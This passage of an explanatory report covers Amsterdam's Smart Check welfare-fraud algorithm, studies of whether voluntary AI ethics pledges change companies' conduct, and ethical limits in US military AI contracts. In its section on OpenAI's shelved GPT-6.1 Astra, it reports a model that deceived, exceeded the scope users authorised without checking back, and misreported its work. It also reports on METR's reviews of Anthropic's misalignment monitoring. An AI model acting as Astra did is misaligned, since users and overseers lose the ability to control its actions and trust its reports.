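Even the gap in missed cases would shrink, from about 15 points to 3. Amsterdam faced a real trade-off, but not one that the theorems made inevitable. Reweighting gave the model no new information about applicants, so it mostly redistributed errors rather than removing them.

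### Approval for a live pilot

By early 2023 the city had many safeguards. TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) says the city wrote a *Fairness Handbook* in 2022. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. In the government's public Algorithm Register, the city reported assessments of the effects on data protection and human rights, and training to stop staff from relying too much on the model (English entry: *Researchworthiness*).

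Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, still thought the project was fundamentally wrong. He warned that a model that treated migrants fairly on average could be unfair to migrant women, and that correcting for this could leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off. Nobody could check every combination. He also questioned whether the city should use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they would do next.

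Elected councillors heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. They had shown interest in the subject by October 2020, when the city responded by letter to a request to inform them how it prevented bias in handling welfare applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council about Smart Check rather than asking it to decide.

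### What happened in the pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023. The city gives April to August on its research site and April to July in the Algorithm Register. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The first model's error rates show how this could happen. That model caught about 44% of the Dutch applicants who were worth investigating and wrongly flagged about 26% of the others. In the data behind those figures, roughly half of applicants were worth investigating, and 60% of flags were right. If only 70 of 1,000 applicants were worth investigating, the same error rates would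 produce about 31 correct flags and 240 wrong ones. The city would then investigate more than a quarter of applicants and find nothing in about eight out of nine cases.

A higher threshold could have reduced false alarms, but the bias was harder to explain, and it now ran in the opposite direction from the bias in the first tests. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had shown the same pattern. Because staff decided which flags were unfounded, their habits may have influenced these figures, though nobody has established the cause.

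Chance may also have contributed to the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, or about 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 8% of the time even if the model treated men and women identically. The city could reasonably worry about such a result, but it could not be confident that the model was biased against women.

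This may help explain why the city's account is milder. The city reports on its research site that the bias analysis was inconclusive and that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found no such improvement. Its reporters also note that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers therefore depends partly on whether the pilot's applicants resembled earlier applicants.

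The audit has limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so reporters wrote the tests, officials ran them and the reporters received only totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied false numbers, but it saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched internal reports. More seriously, the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship, so they can't show whether de Zwart was right about migrant women.

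### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city would continue only if it could be certain that the model did not discriminate unintentionally, and his staff could not provide that certainty. De Koning wanted perhaps 12 more months to improve the system. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended that the city end the pilot, because the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and nobody had shown that the system was necessary or useful enough to justify it.

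More testing could never have provided certainty. A year earlier, *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a Rathenau Instituut briefing for parliament, had explained that nobody can fully rule out discrimination by a learning system, since it may start to use characteristics that correlate with ethnicity or gender. Amnesty International (2023) likewise considers it virtually impossible to build such systems without bias. If the city had set a limit on how large a gap it would tolerate, and had enough cases to measure that gap, Smart Check could have either passed or failed.

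Sources disagree about when the whole project ended. The city says councillors endorsed the alderman's decision on 17 April, apparently in 2024, and ruled out further development. Lighthouse Reports says the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as "out of use". But it still includes the claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do. The entry does not explain why Amsterdam gave the system up.

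### Whether responsible AI worked

One reading is that the guidance worked. The city looked for bias, gave outsiders the means to check its work, and stopped after a few months when the results were bad. Other agencies have done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency had never audited its own model for bias. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), a study of Dutch public agencies, found that they had generally not made the risk of discrimination an explicit part of developing automated risk-selection tools. The response rate was low, so this finding is only indicative, but Amsterdam does seem to have been unusually careful.

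Critics argue that the city put all this care into the wrong question. De Zwart says it used every responsible-AI tool and still went ahead with a bad idea. He would rather have an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. IJmker thinks the many protocols hid political questions about when profiling is justified, and that the money might have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

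The record supports both views, on different decisions. The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, so the tests had consequences. There was no such condition on whether to profile applicants at all. The Participation Council raised that question in March 2022, before the team had found the bias in its first model, and a serious answer then could have saved much of the money. The guidance seems to have worked well for exposing a faulty model but did little to make anyone justify the project.

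Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is uneasy about the decision for another reason. When the city dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a faulty model applies the same error to every applicant, but this is a reason to examine caseworkers as well. The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. In *Antwoord van minister Aartsen*, Aartsen (2026) responded to parliamentary questions about large differences in how applications are treated, even within a single municipality.

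Bodaar says that Amsterdam won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but the argument continues nationally. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism, has advised the government on profiling. Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations, arguing that existing limits often provide too little counterweight in practice.

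### What applicants could have enforced

Applicants had some protection at every stage, but most of it depended on the city's goodwill:

| Stage | What protected applicants | Could they enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The city left out characteristics such as age and nationality | Only if the design was unlawful |
| Tests on past applications | Re-examination had no consequences for them | Probably not; the city chose to test this way |
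| Live pilot | One employee checked the flag, another investigated and a third decided | Partly, by challenging the final decision |
| End of the pilot | The alderman stopped it and councillors agreed | No |

If the city had continued, an applicant who was refused benefits could have gone to court. Courts do overturn such decisions. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Onrechtmatige terugvorderingen in de bijstand* (2023) concerns a ruling that Rotterdam had unlawfully withdrawn and reclaimed three years of someone's welfare. But an applicant whom the model wrongly flagged would normally have received her benefits in the end, so she would have had no refusal to challenge. The harm to her would have been a home visit and a late payment, which Amsterdam had tried to distribute fairly.

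She might have turned to data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The Dutch data protection authority advised in 2024 that selecting files for staff to examine falls outside the ban if any such effects come only after meaningful human involvement. Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament, lists the authority's five conditions:

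- the organisation investigates and addresses discrimination beforehand
- it tests for discrimination regularly afterwards
- legal effects follow only after meaningful human involvement
- selection has no other significant effects on the person
- the person can find out about the selection if a decision follows

Amsterdam's three employees would probably have satisfied the condition about human involvement, but the city would have had more difficulty with the others. After the pilot, it could hardly have claimed to have dealt with discrimination, and an applicant could have argued that a delay in her rent money was a significant effect. The law is also unsettled. Drouen and colleagues report that the state's own lawyers thought Article 22 could probably apply to this kind of selection.

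A complainant could also have alleged discrimination to the data protection authority or the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which both supervise public bodies and can act on complaints. The institute's *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2025) sets specific norms on race and nationality. The complainant would have needed figures for whole groups, which Amsterdam, unusually, had disclosed, and she would have needed to know that an algorithm had selected her. Agencies in the national study said that their decisions don't mention selection by an algorithm, although some were working on it.

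The broadest claim would have been that the whole scheme violated the right to privacy. In February 2020 a court in The Hague declared the national system SyRI unlawful because its legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*). Amsterdam could have replied that its model was narrower and more open to scrutiny. But the Participation Council's objection was about the same balance, since it argued that the city was processing every applicant's data to find a few irregularities. Unlike the council, a judge could have ordered the city to stop.

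## Judging whether a voluntary commitment changes conduct

A judge could have ordered Amsterdam to stop using Smart Check, but most promises about responsible AI never come before a judge. Companies make them in published principles, pledges to governments and their own safety policies. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of triage software may well find similar principles on both websites. It needs to know whether either supplier does anything differently because of them.

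### Why principles work better in medicine

AI ethics took most of its principles from medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that principles work in medicine because it has four things that AI development lacks.

The first is a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Software developers work for companies whose main duty is to shareholders, so developers and the people their systems affect may want different things. This had hardly changed by 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit, but that gives a patient in the triage queue no claim on the company. The hospital's doctors and nurses still owe her their usual duties, whatever software they use.

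Medicine also has a long professional history, and doctors learned many of its norms from terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. AI is starting to develop a similar history. Amsterdam's officials, for example, designed Smart Check with the childcare benefits scandal in mind. But AI developers come from many disciplines and have no common training, so a lesson that Dutch civil servants learned may never reach an engineer in California.

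The third gap, the lack of proven methods for putting principles into practice, has probably narrowed the most, since IEEE 7000, Ethics by Design and the NIST framework all appeared after Mittelstadt's paper. But he asked for methods shown to work in commercial development, and there is still little evidence that these do. For instance, the study of instructions for coding agents recorded what developers had written but did not measure whether anyone was treated better as a result.

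A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. The main computing associations can expel a member, but that person can still write software. Mittelstadt proposes licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with face recognition for the police. The EU has since passed the AI Act, but its main high-risk duties don't apply yet and it doesn't license individual developers. Mittelstadt also wants AI ethics to deal with organisations and their business models, because an employee who puts the public first may suffer serious personal consequences.

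Mittelstadt accepts that medicine's codes have not prevented all negligence. He cites a meta-analysis in which merely having a code of ethics had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The hospital could therefore ask each supplier for an example of when its principles stopped or delayed something.

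### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, affects what developers say they would do. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", for each of 11 situations.

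One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals.

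This study is only limited evidence against codes. The cases were hypothetical, and participants saw the code in a single questionnaire, without training, colleagues or any penalty for ignoring it. The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed reminder with a vague one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more. If the code had persuaded one developer in ten to refuse, the study would probably have missed it. The paper also cites several experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code.

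The results were more encouraging among students who recognised the Volkswagen story from the news. None of these 19 chose to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they can connect those decisions with well-known cases. That fits Mittelstadt's point about professional history, but the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow such scandals may already care more about ethics.

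Interviews suggest why good intentions may have little effect at work. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes a study of three Finnish health startups whose developers considered transparency a goal but did not formally pursue it. Asked about accountability, one participant replied that "our responsibility is to keep the project on schedule". Three companies can't represent an industry, but these developers did not seem hostile to ethics, and a printed code of ethics would not have given any of them the time or the job of applying it.

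### Scoring companies' pledges to the White House

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

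*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Two researchers separately scored each company, using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues' summary gives an average of 17% there, with 11 companies at zero, while their detailed scores give 23%, with ten at zero. The two differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed among the zeros in the summary.

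These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ considerably from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that guarded its weights well but sensibly kept the details private would still get zero. A company could also earn a point from its own account of its conduct, since the researchers used no leaks, journalism or outside tests. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

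Companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed the four indicators on labelling AI-generated content. This gave them four of the 30 points, or 13%, which is as much as Apple scored in total.

Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show that the pledges had changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its existing practices were closer to the commitments. To estimate a pledge's effect, researchers would have to compare how signatories' conduct changed after it with how conduct changed at similar companies that did not sign. Suppose the share of signatories using outside testers rises from 40% to 80%, while the share of similar companies doing so rises from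 40% to 70%. The pledge could then explain about 10 points of the signatories' 40-point increase.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. They want commitments to suit each company's role, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly uses other people's models. They also suggest companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet it. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, though they don't treat the page as proof that the company kept them.

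The hospital should be careful with even the best of these scores. They describe companies' documents as they stood in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how a supplier tests a model it released in 2026.

### Ethics washing and the replies to it

Critics call it ethics washing when companies use ethical language to gain trust or delay regulation without changing their conduct. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) links ethics washing to codes that give developers too little guidance to act on. The researcher Ben Wagner argued in 2018 that ethics can become a way to escape regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger drew on his experience as a member of the EU's expert group on AI when he made the charge of ethics washing. He had worked on a list of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should be off limits, and he protested publicly when the guidelines presented them as "critical concerns" instead.

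Mittelstadt explains that companies are strongly tempted to sign vague codes because signing is free and may immediately make them look more trustworthy. Even if most suppliers are sincere, the hospital can't use published principles to tell a careful supplier from a careless one if both can publish the same principles for free.

One argument for public commitments is that other people can cite them. An employee can object that a project breaks the company's principles, which is safer than objecting that it offends her own. Investors can ask what the company has spent on a commitment, and journalists can report a breach. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies against their own commitments only because those commitments were public. But this argument holds only if the wording is specific enough to hold the company to and people can find out what the company did. If an employee complains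 that the company has failed to "advance privacy", for example, it will probably reply that it already does so.

Another defence is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of soft ethics, which concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. Amsterdam's alderman, for example, ended the city's pilot although no court had ordered it. If people dismissed every voluntary standard as public relations, they would find it harder to object when an organisation's plans were lawful but wrong. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti has warned against this kind of "ethics bashing", in which critics reject moral philosophy because companies misuse it.

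Corrêa and colleagues agree that ethics has its own purpose, but say it should not serve as a soft version of the law. They want legislators to regulate the AI industry and the people who work in it. This seems right for protections that people cannot do without. It doesn't help the hospital choose between the suppliers this year, because the hospital can't prove whether either supplier's motives are good. The hospital can look for cases where a company kept a promise that was expensive to keep.

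### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release it, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done.

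OpenAI gave up the launch after poor test results, even though it had a finished model and a release date, and its rivals release new models every few months. This is good evidence that internal safety standards can affect what a company does.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence that a company will keep a promise that conflicts with its commercial interests. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back. The commercial loss was also limited, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model that customers love but that endangers people who never use it.

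OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. To judge how demanding the standard is, an outsider would need to know the pass mark, whether the company set it before seeing the results, and how often it had released a model that fell short. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it earlier the same day, so it isn't clear when the public would otherwise have found out.

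### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic wrote its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and publishes reports on the risks of its models. In its August 2026 report, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

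Anthropic volunteered that the safeguard was missing, which a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to do. But it did so only after the safeguard had been missing for 11 months, which shows that outsiders can learn little about a safety measure from its announcement.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring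 was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

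METR had much more access for two further publications in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers can't check it. They do know that evidence is missing, because METR had secured the right to disclose redactions.

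Outside review has also changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that part of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. Improving the report is useful but does not necessarily make the model safer.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published before these later reviews, flatly argues that it is not. Gyges argues that METR is too small and that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR itself discloses. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges was responding to a promise by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which Amodei compared to the access of supervisors that regulators place in banks.

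The October review is evidence that METR would not simply flatter Anthropic, but METR lacks a bank supervisor's power. Anthropic decides what METR sees and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR also cannot stop a release or compensate anyone.

Anthropic can also change the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for dropping a commitment from the third version of its RSP. Under that commitment, Anthropic would slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed steps that had been costly for the company, including supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and applying very strict filters to biological questions.

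Both men have a point. A company can make expensive choices for the sake of safety and also withdraw a promise that might have forced it to make more of them. But people who have to plan around the company's conduct can rely on a promise in a way they can't rely on a good record, so the withdrawal is a loss. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may well improve a threshold, but when a company sets a limit, measures itself against it and can revise it between reports, readers need to compare the old wording with the new.

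### Four questions for any pledge

Suppose one of the hospital's suppliers says on its website, "We are committed to rigorous, independent testing of our products." The hospital can find out whether this commitment changes the supplier's conduct by asking four questions.

A voluntary commitment should be specific enough that the supplier can name the test, the products it covers and the result that would count as failure. For example, a supplier could commit to having an outside laboratory test whether nurses catch 40 planted errors before every major update, and to withholding the update if they miss more than four.

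A commitment that the supplier can edit overnight lasts only as long as the supplier wants to keep it. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons when it rewrote its principles in 2025. The hospital should keep a dated copy of the commitment and ask for advance notice of any change, for example 90 days, so that it has time to react.

A hospital judging a supplier's voluntary commitment should ask who checks it, because an "independent" tester could be a laboratory that the supplier chose, pays and can silence. The hospital should also ask what the testers are allowed to see, whether they can publish without permission, and whether they have to reveal what the supplier removed.

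Whether a supplier keeps a voluntary commitment depends partly on what breaking it would cost. Mittelstadt points out that a company's fear for its reputation lasts only as long as the public remembers. Suppose the supplier would lose €4 million by delaying an update that failed the test. If it releases the update anyway, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing €5 million in sales. The expected cost of breaking the commitment is €0.5 million, so a supplier that cared only about money would release the update.

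Now suppose that outside checks raise the chance of discovery to 50%, and that customers who discover a breach can cancel orders worth €30 million. The supplier's expected cost of breaking its promise rises to €15 million. Better checks alone would have raised it only to €2.5 million, and the right to cancel alone to €3 million, so with only one of them the supplier would still save money by breaking the promise. With these figures the hospital needs both, and the surest way to get them is to put the promise in the contract.

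## Writing ethical limits into a contract: AI for the US military

Writing a principle into a contract gives the other party the right to complain and a remedy for breach. If a supplier of triage software breaks a promise in its contract, the hospital can cancel its order or sue for its losses. A patient who waited too long because of a faulty update usually can't enforce that promise, and if the contract is confidential, she can't find out what the supplier promised.

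In military AI, the supplier wants to limit what its customer does. In 2025 and 2026, leading American AI companies negotiated with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over two uses of their models: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that can choose and kill people without human control. The people the military might watch or kill had no part in the negotiations, and much of the resulting text is secret.

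### Google's principles from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help find targets. Employees protested and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed this pledge from its website in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

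Nobody outside Google could have enforced the pledge. It depended largely on pressure from Google's staff, whose opposition had led the company to end its work on Maven. Staff have since lost much of their influence. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs have also made tech workers easier to ignore.

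In April 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter opposing a classified deal with the Pentagon. Hours later, the news site The Information reported that Google had signed one, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

Yet in February 2026, a year after deleting the pledge, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware reports that it left after an internal ethics review. This suggests that a company's own ethical judgement can still change what it does, even without a public pledge or a contract. But outsiders don't know what standard the reviewers applied, and Google could apply a different one next time. Google was also free to leave. A supplier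 probably has the most influence over military uses before it signs a contract, when it would lose only the business by refusing.

### What Google's reported wording does

The public knows the terms of Google's classified agreement from press reports, which rely mainly on The Information and its unnamed source. In a statement to the Washington Examiner for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Google called its approach to such work "responsible" without setting out the clauses. The main reported terms are:

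- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the parties agree that it "should not be used for" these purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

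Suppose a military intelligence office buys location records for 200,000 phones from a data broker and asks the model which owners attended a protest, where they live and whom they meet. If 5,000 attended and an analyst needed half an hour for each, the work would take the analyst 2,500 hours, or well over a year, while the model might finish it in an afternoon.

The request may well be lawful. The US Constitution and several statutes restrict searches and surveillance, but legal experts told Nolan that the authorities can buy personal data on the open market and analyse it with AI. The phrase "any lawful government purpose" would then cover compiling the list of protesters.

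The office could also argue that the limit on surveillance doesn't stop it. Contracts normally use "must not" or "shall not" for prohibitions. "Should not" is closer to advice, and "not intended for" describes a product without any promise about its use. In the fuller quotation in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the phrase about human oversight comes at the end of the sentence, so it can apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. The office could then say that having an analyst check the list is appropriate oversight.

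If one of Google's filters blocked the request, the office could ask Google to adjust the filter, and eWeek and 9to5Google both report that Google has a duty to do so. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads this as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that prevents a lawful use the government wants. On that reading, the duty is more damaging than the weak verb, because a filter can block a request without a lawsuit and without anyone at Google knowing about it.

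The clause on vetoes covers only "lawful" decisions, so Google might still object to an illegal one. But it would first have to learn what was happening on a classified network, and then persuade somebody that the government had misjudged the law.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the sentence about surveillance and weapons "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", and the reported wording seems to support him. Google could reply that the sentence at least records a shared understanding, which its managers can cite when they raise a concern. Such a record has some value between parties who want to keep working together.

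### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own deal in February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It too accepted "all lawful use". After customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

OpenAI has published only part of the contract. Bullock told Nolan that this part, unlike Google's deal, seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He added that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, considered Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

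The companies also differ in who controls the filters. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The newsletter Memorandum reports that OpenAI planned to place engineers with security clearance in classified settings, where they could presumably see more than Google can.

OpenAI's discretion over its filters may protect people better than a prohibition that nobody can monitor, because OpenAI can use it without going to court. But OpenAI has no duty to anyone to use it. Altman has also accepted that the government decides on operations. According to a partial transcript that Techdirt quotes from CNBC, he told staff that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that".

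The government has since tightened its terms. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a presidential memo from June that requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. OpenAI may therefore have less discretion over a model already in use than its statement suggests.

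### Anthropic's two limits

More is public about Anthropic's terms because the company went to court over them. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed some uses that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

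The California court described this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic trains its models to behave in certain ways, but it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. If the intelligence office had asked Claude for the list of protesters and Claude had complied, the office would have broken the contract and Anthropic would probably never have found out.

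| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, until March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses | Those its usage policy allowed |
| Limit on domestic mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" | Apparently a guarantee against certain kinds | Prohibited |
| Control of safeguards | Google must adjust them on request | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Anthropic trained the model but could not change it after delivery |
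| The list of protesters | Probably allowed | Unclear from the published part | Prohibited, but Anthropic could not see the request |
| Source of the terms | Press reports | OpenAI's statements and a published part | Court findings |

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

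Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation, which relied on two laws.

### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that AI companies are not democratically accountable. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If each supplier set its own limits, soldiers might also have to follow different rules depending on whose software they used.

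Officials also considered the limits dangerous in practice because a commander under missile attack couldn't wait for Anthropic to approve an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

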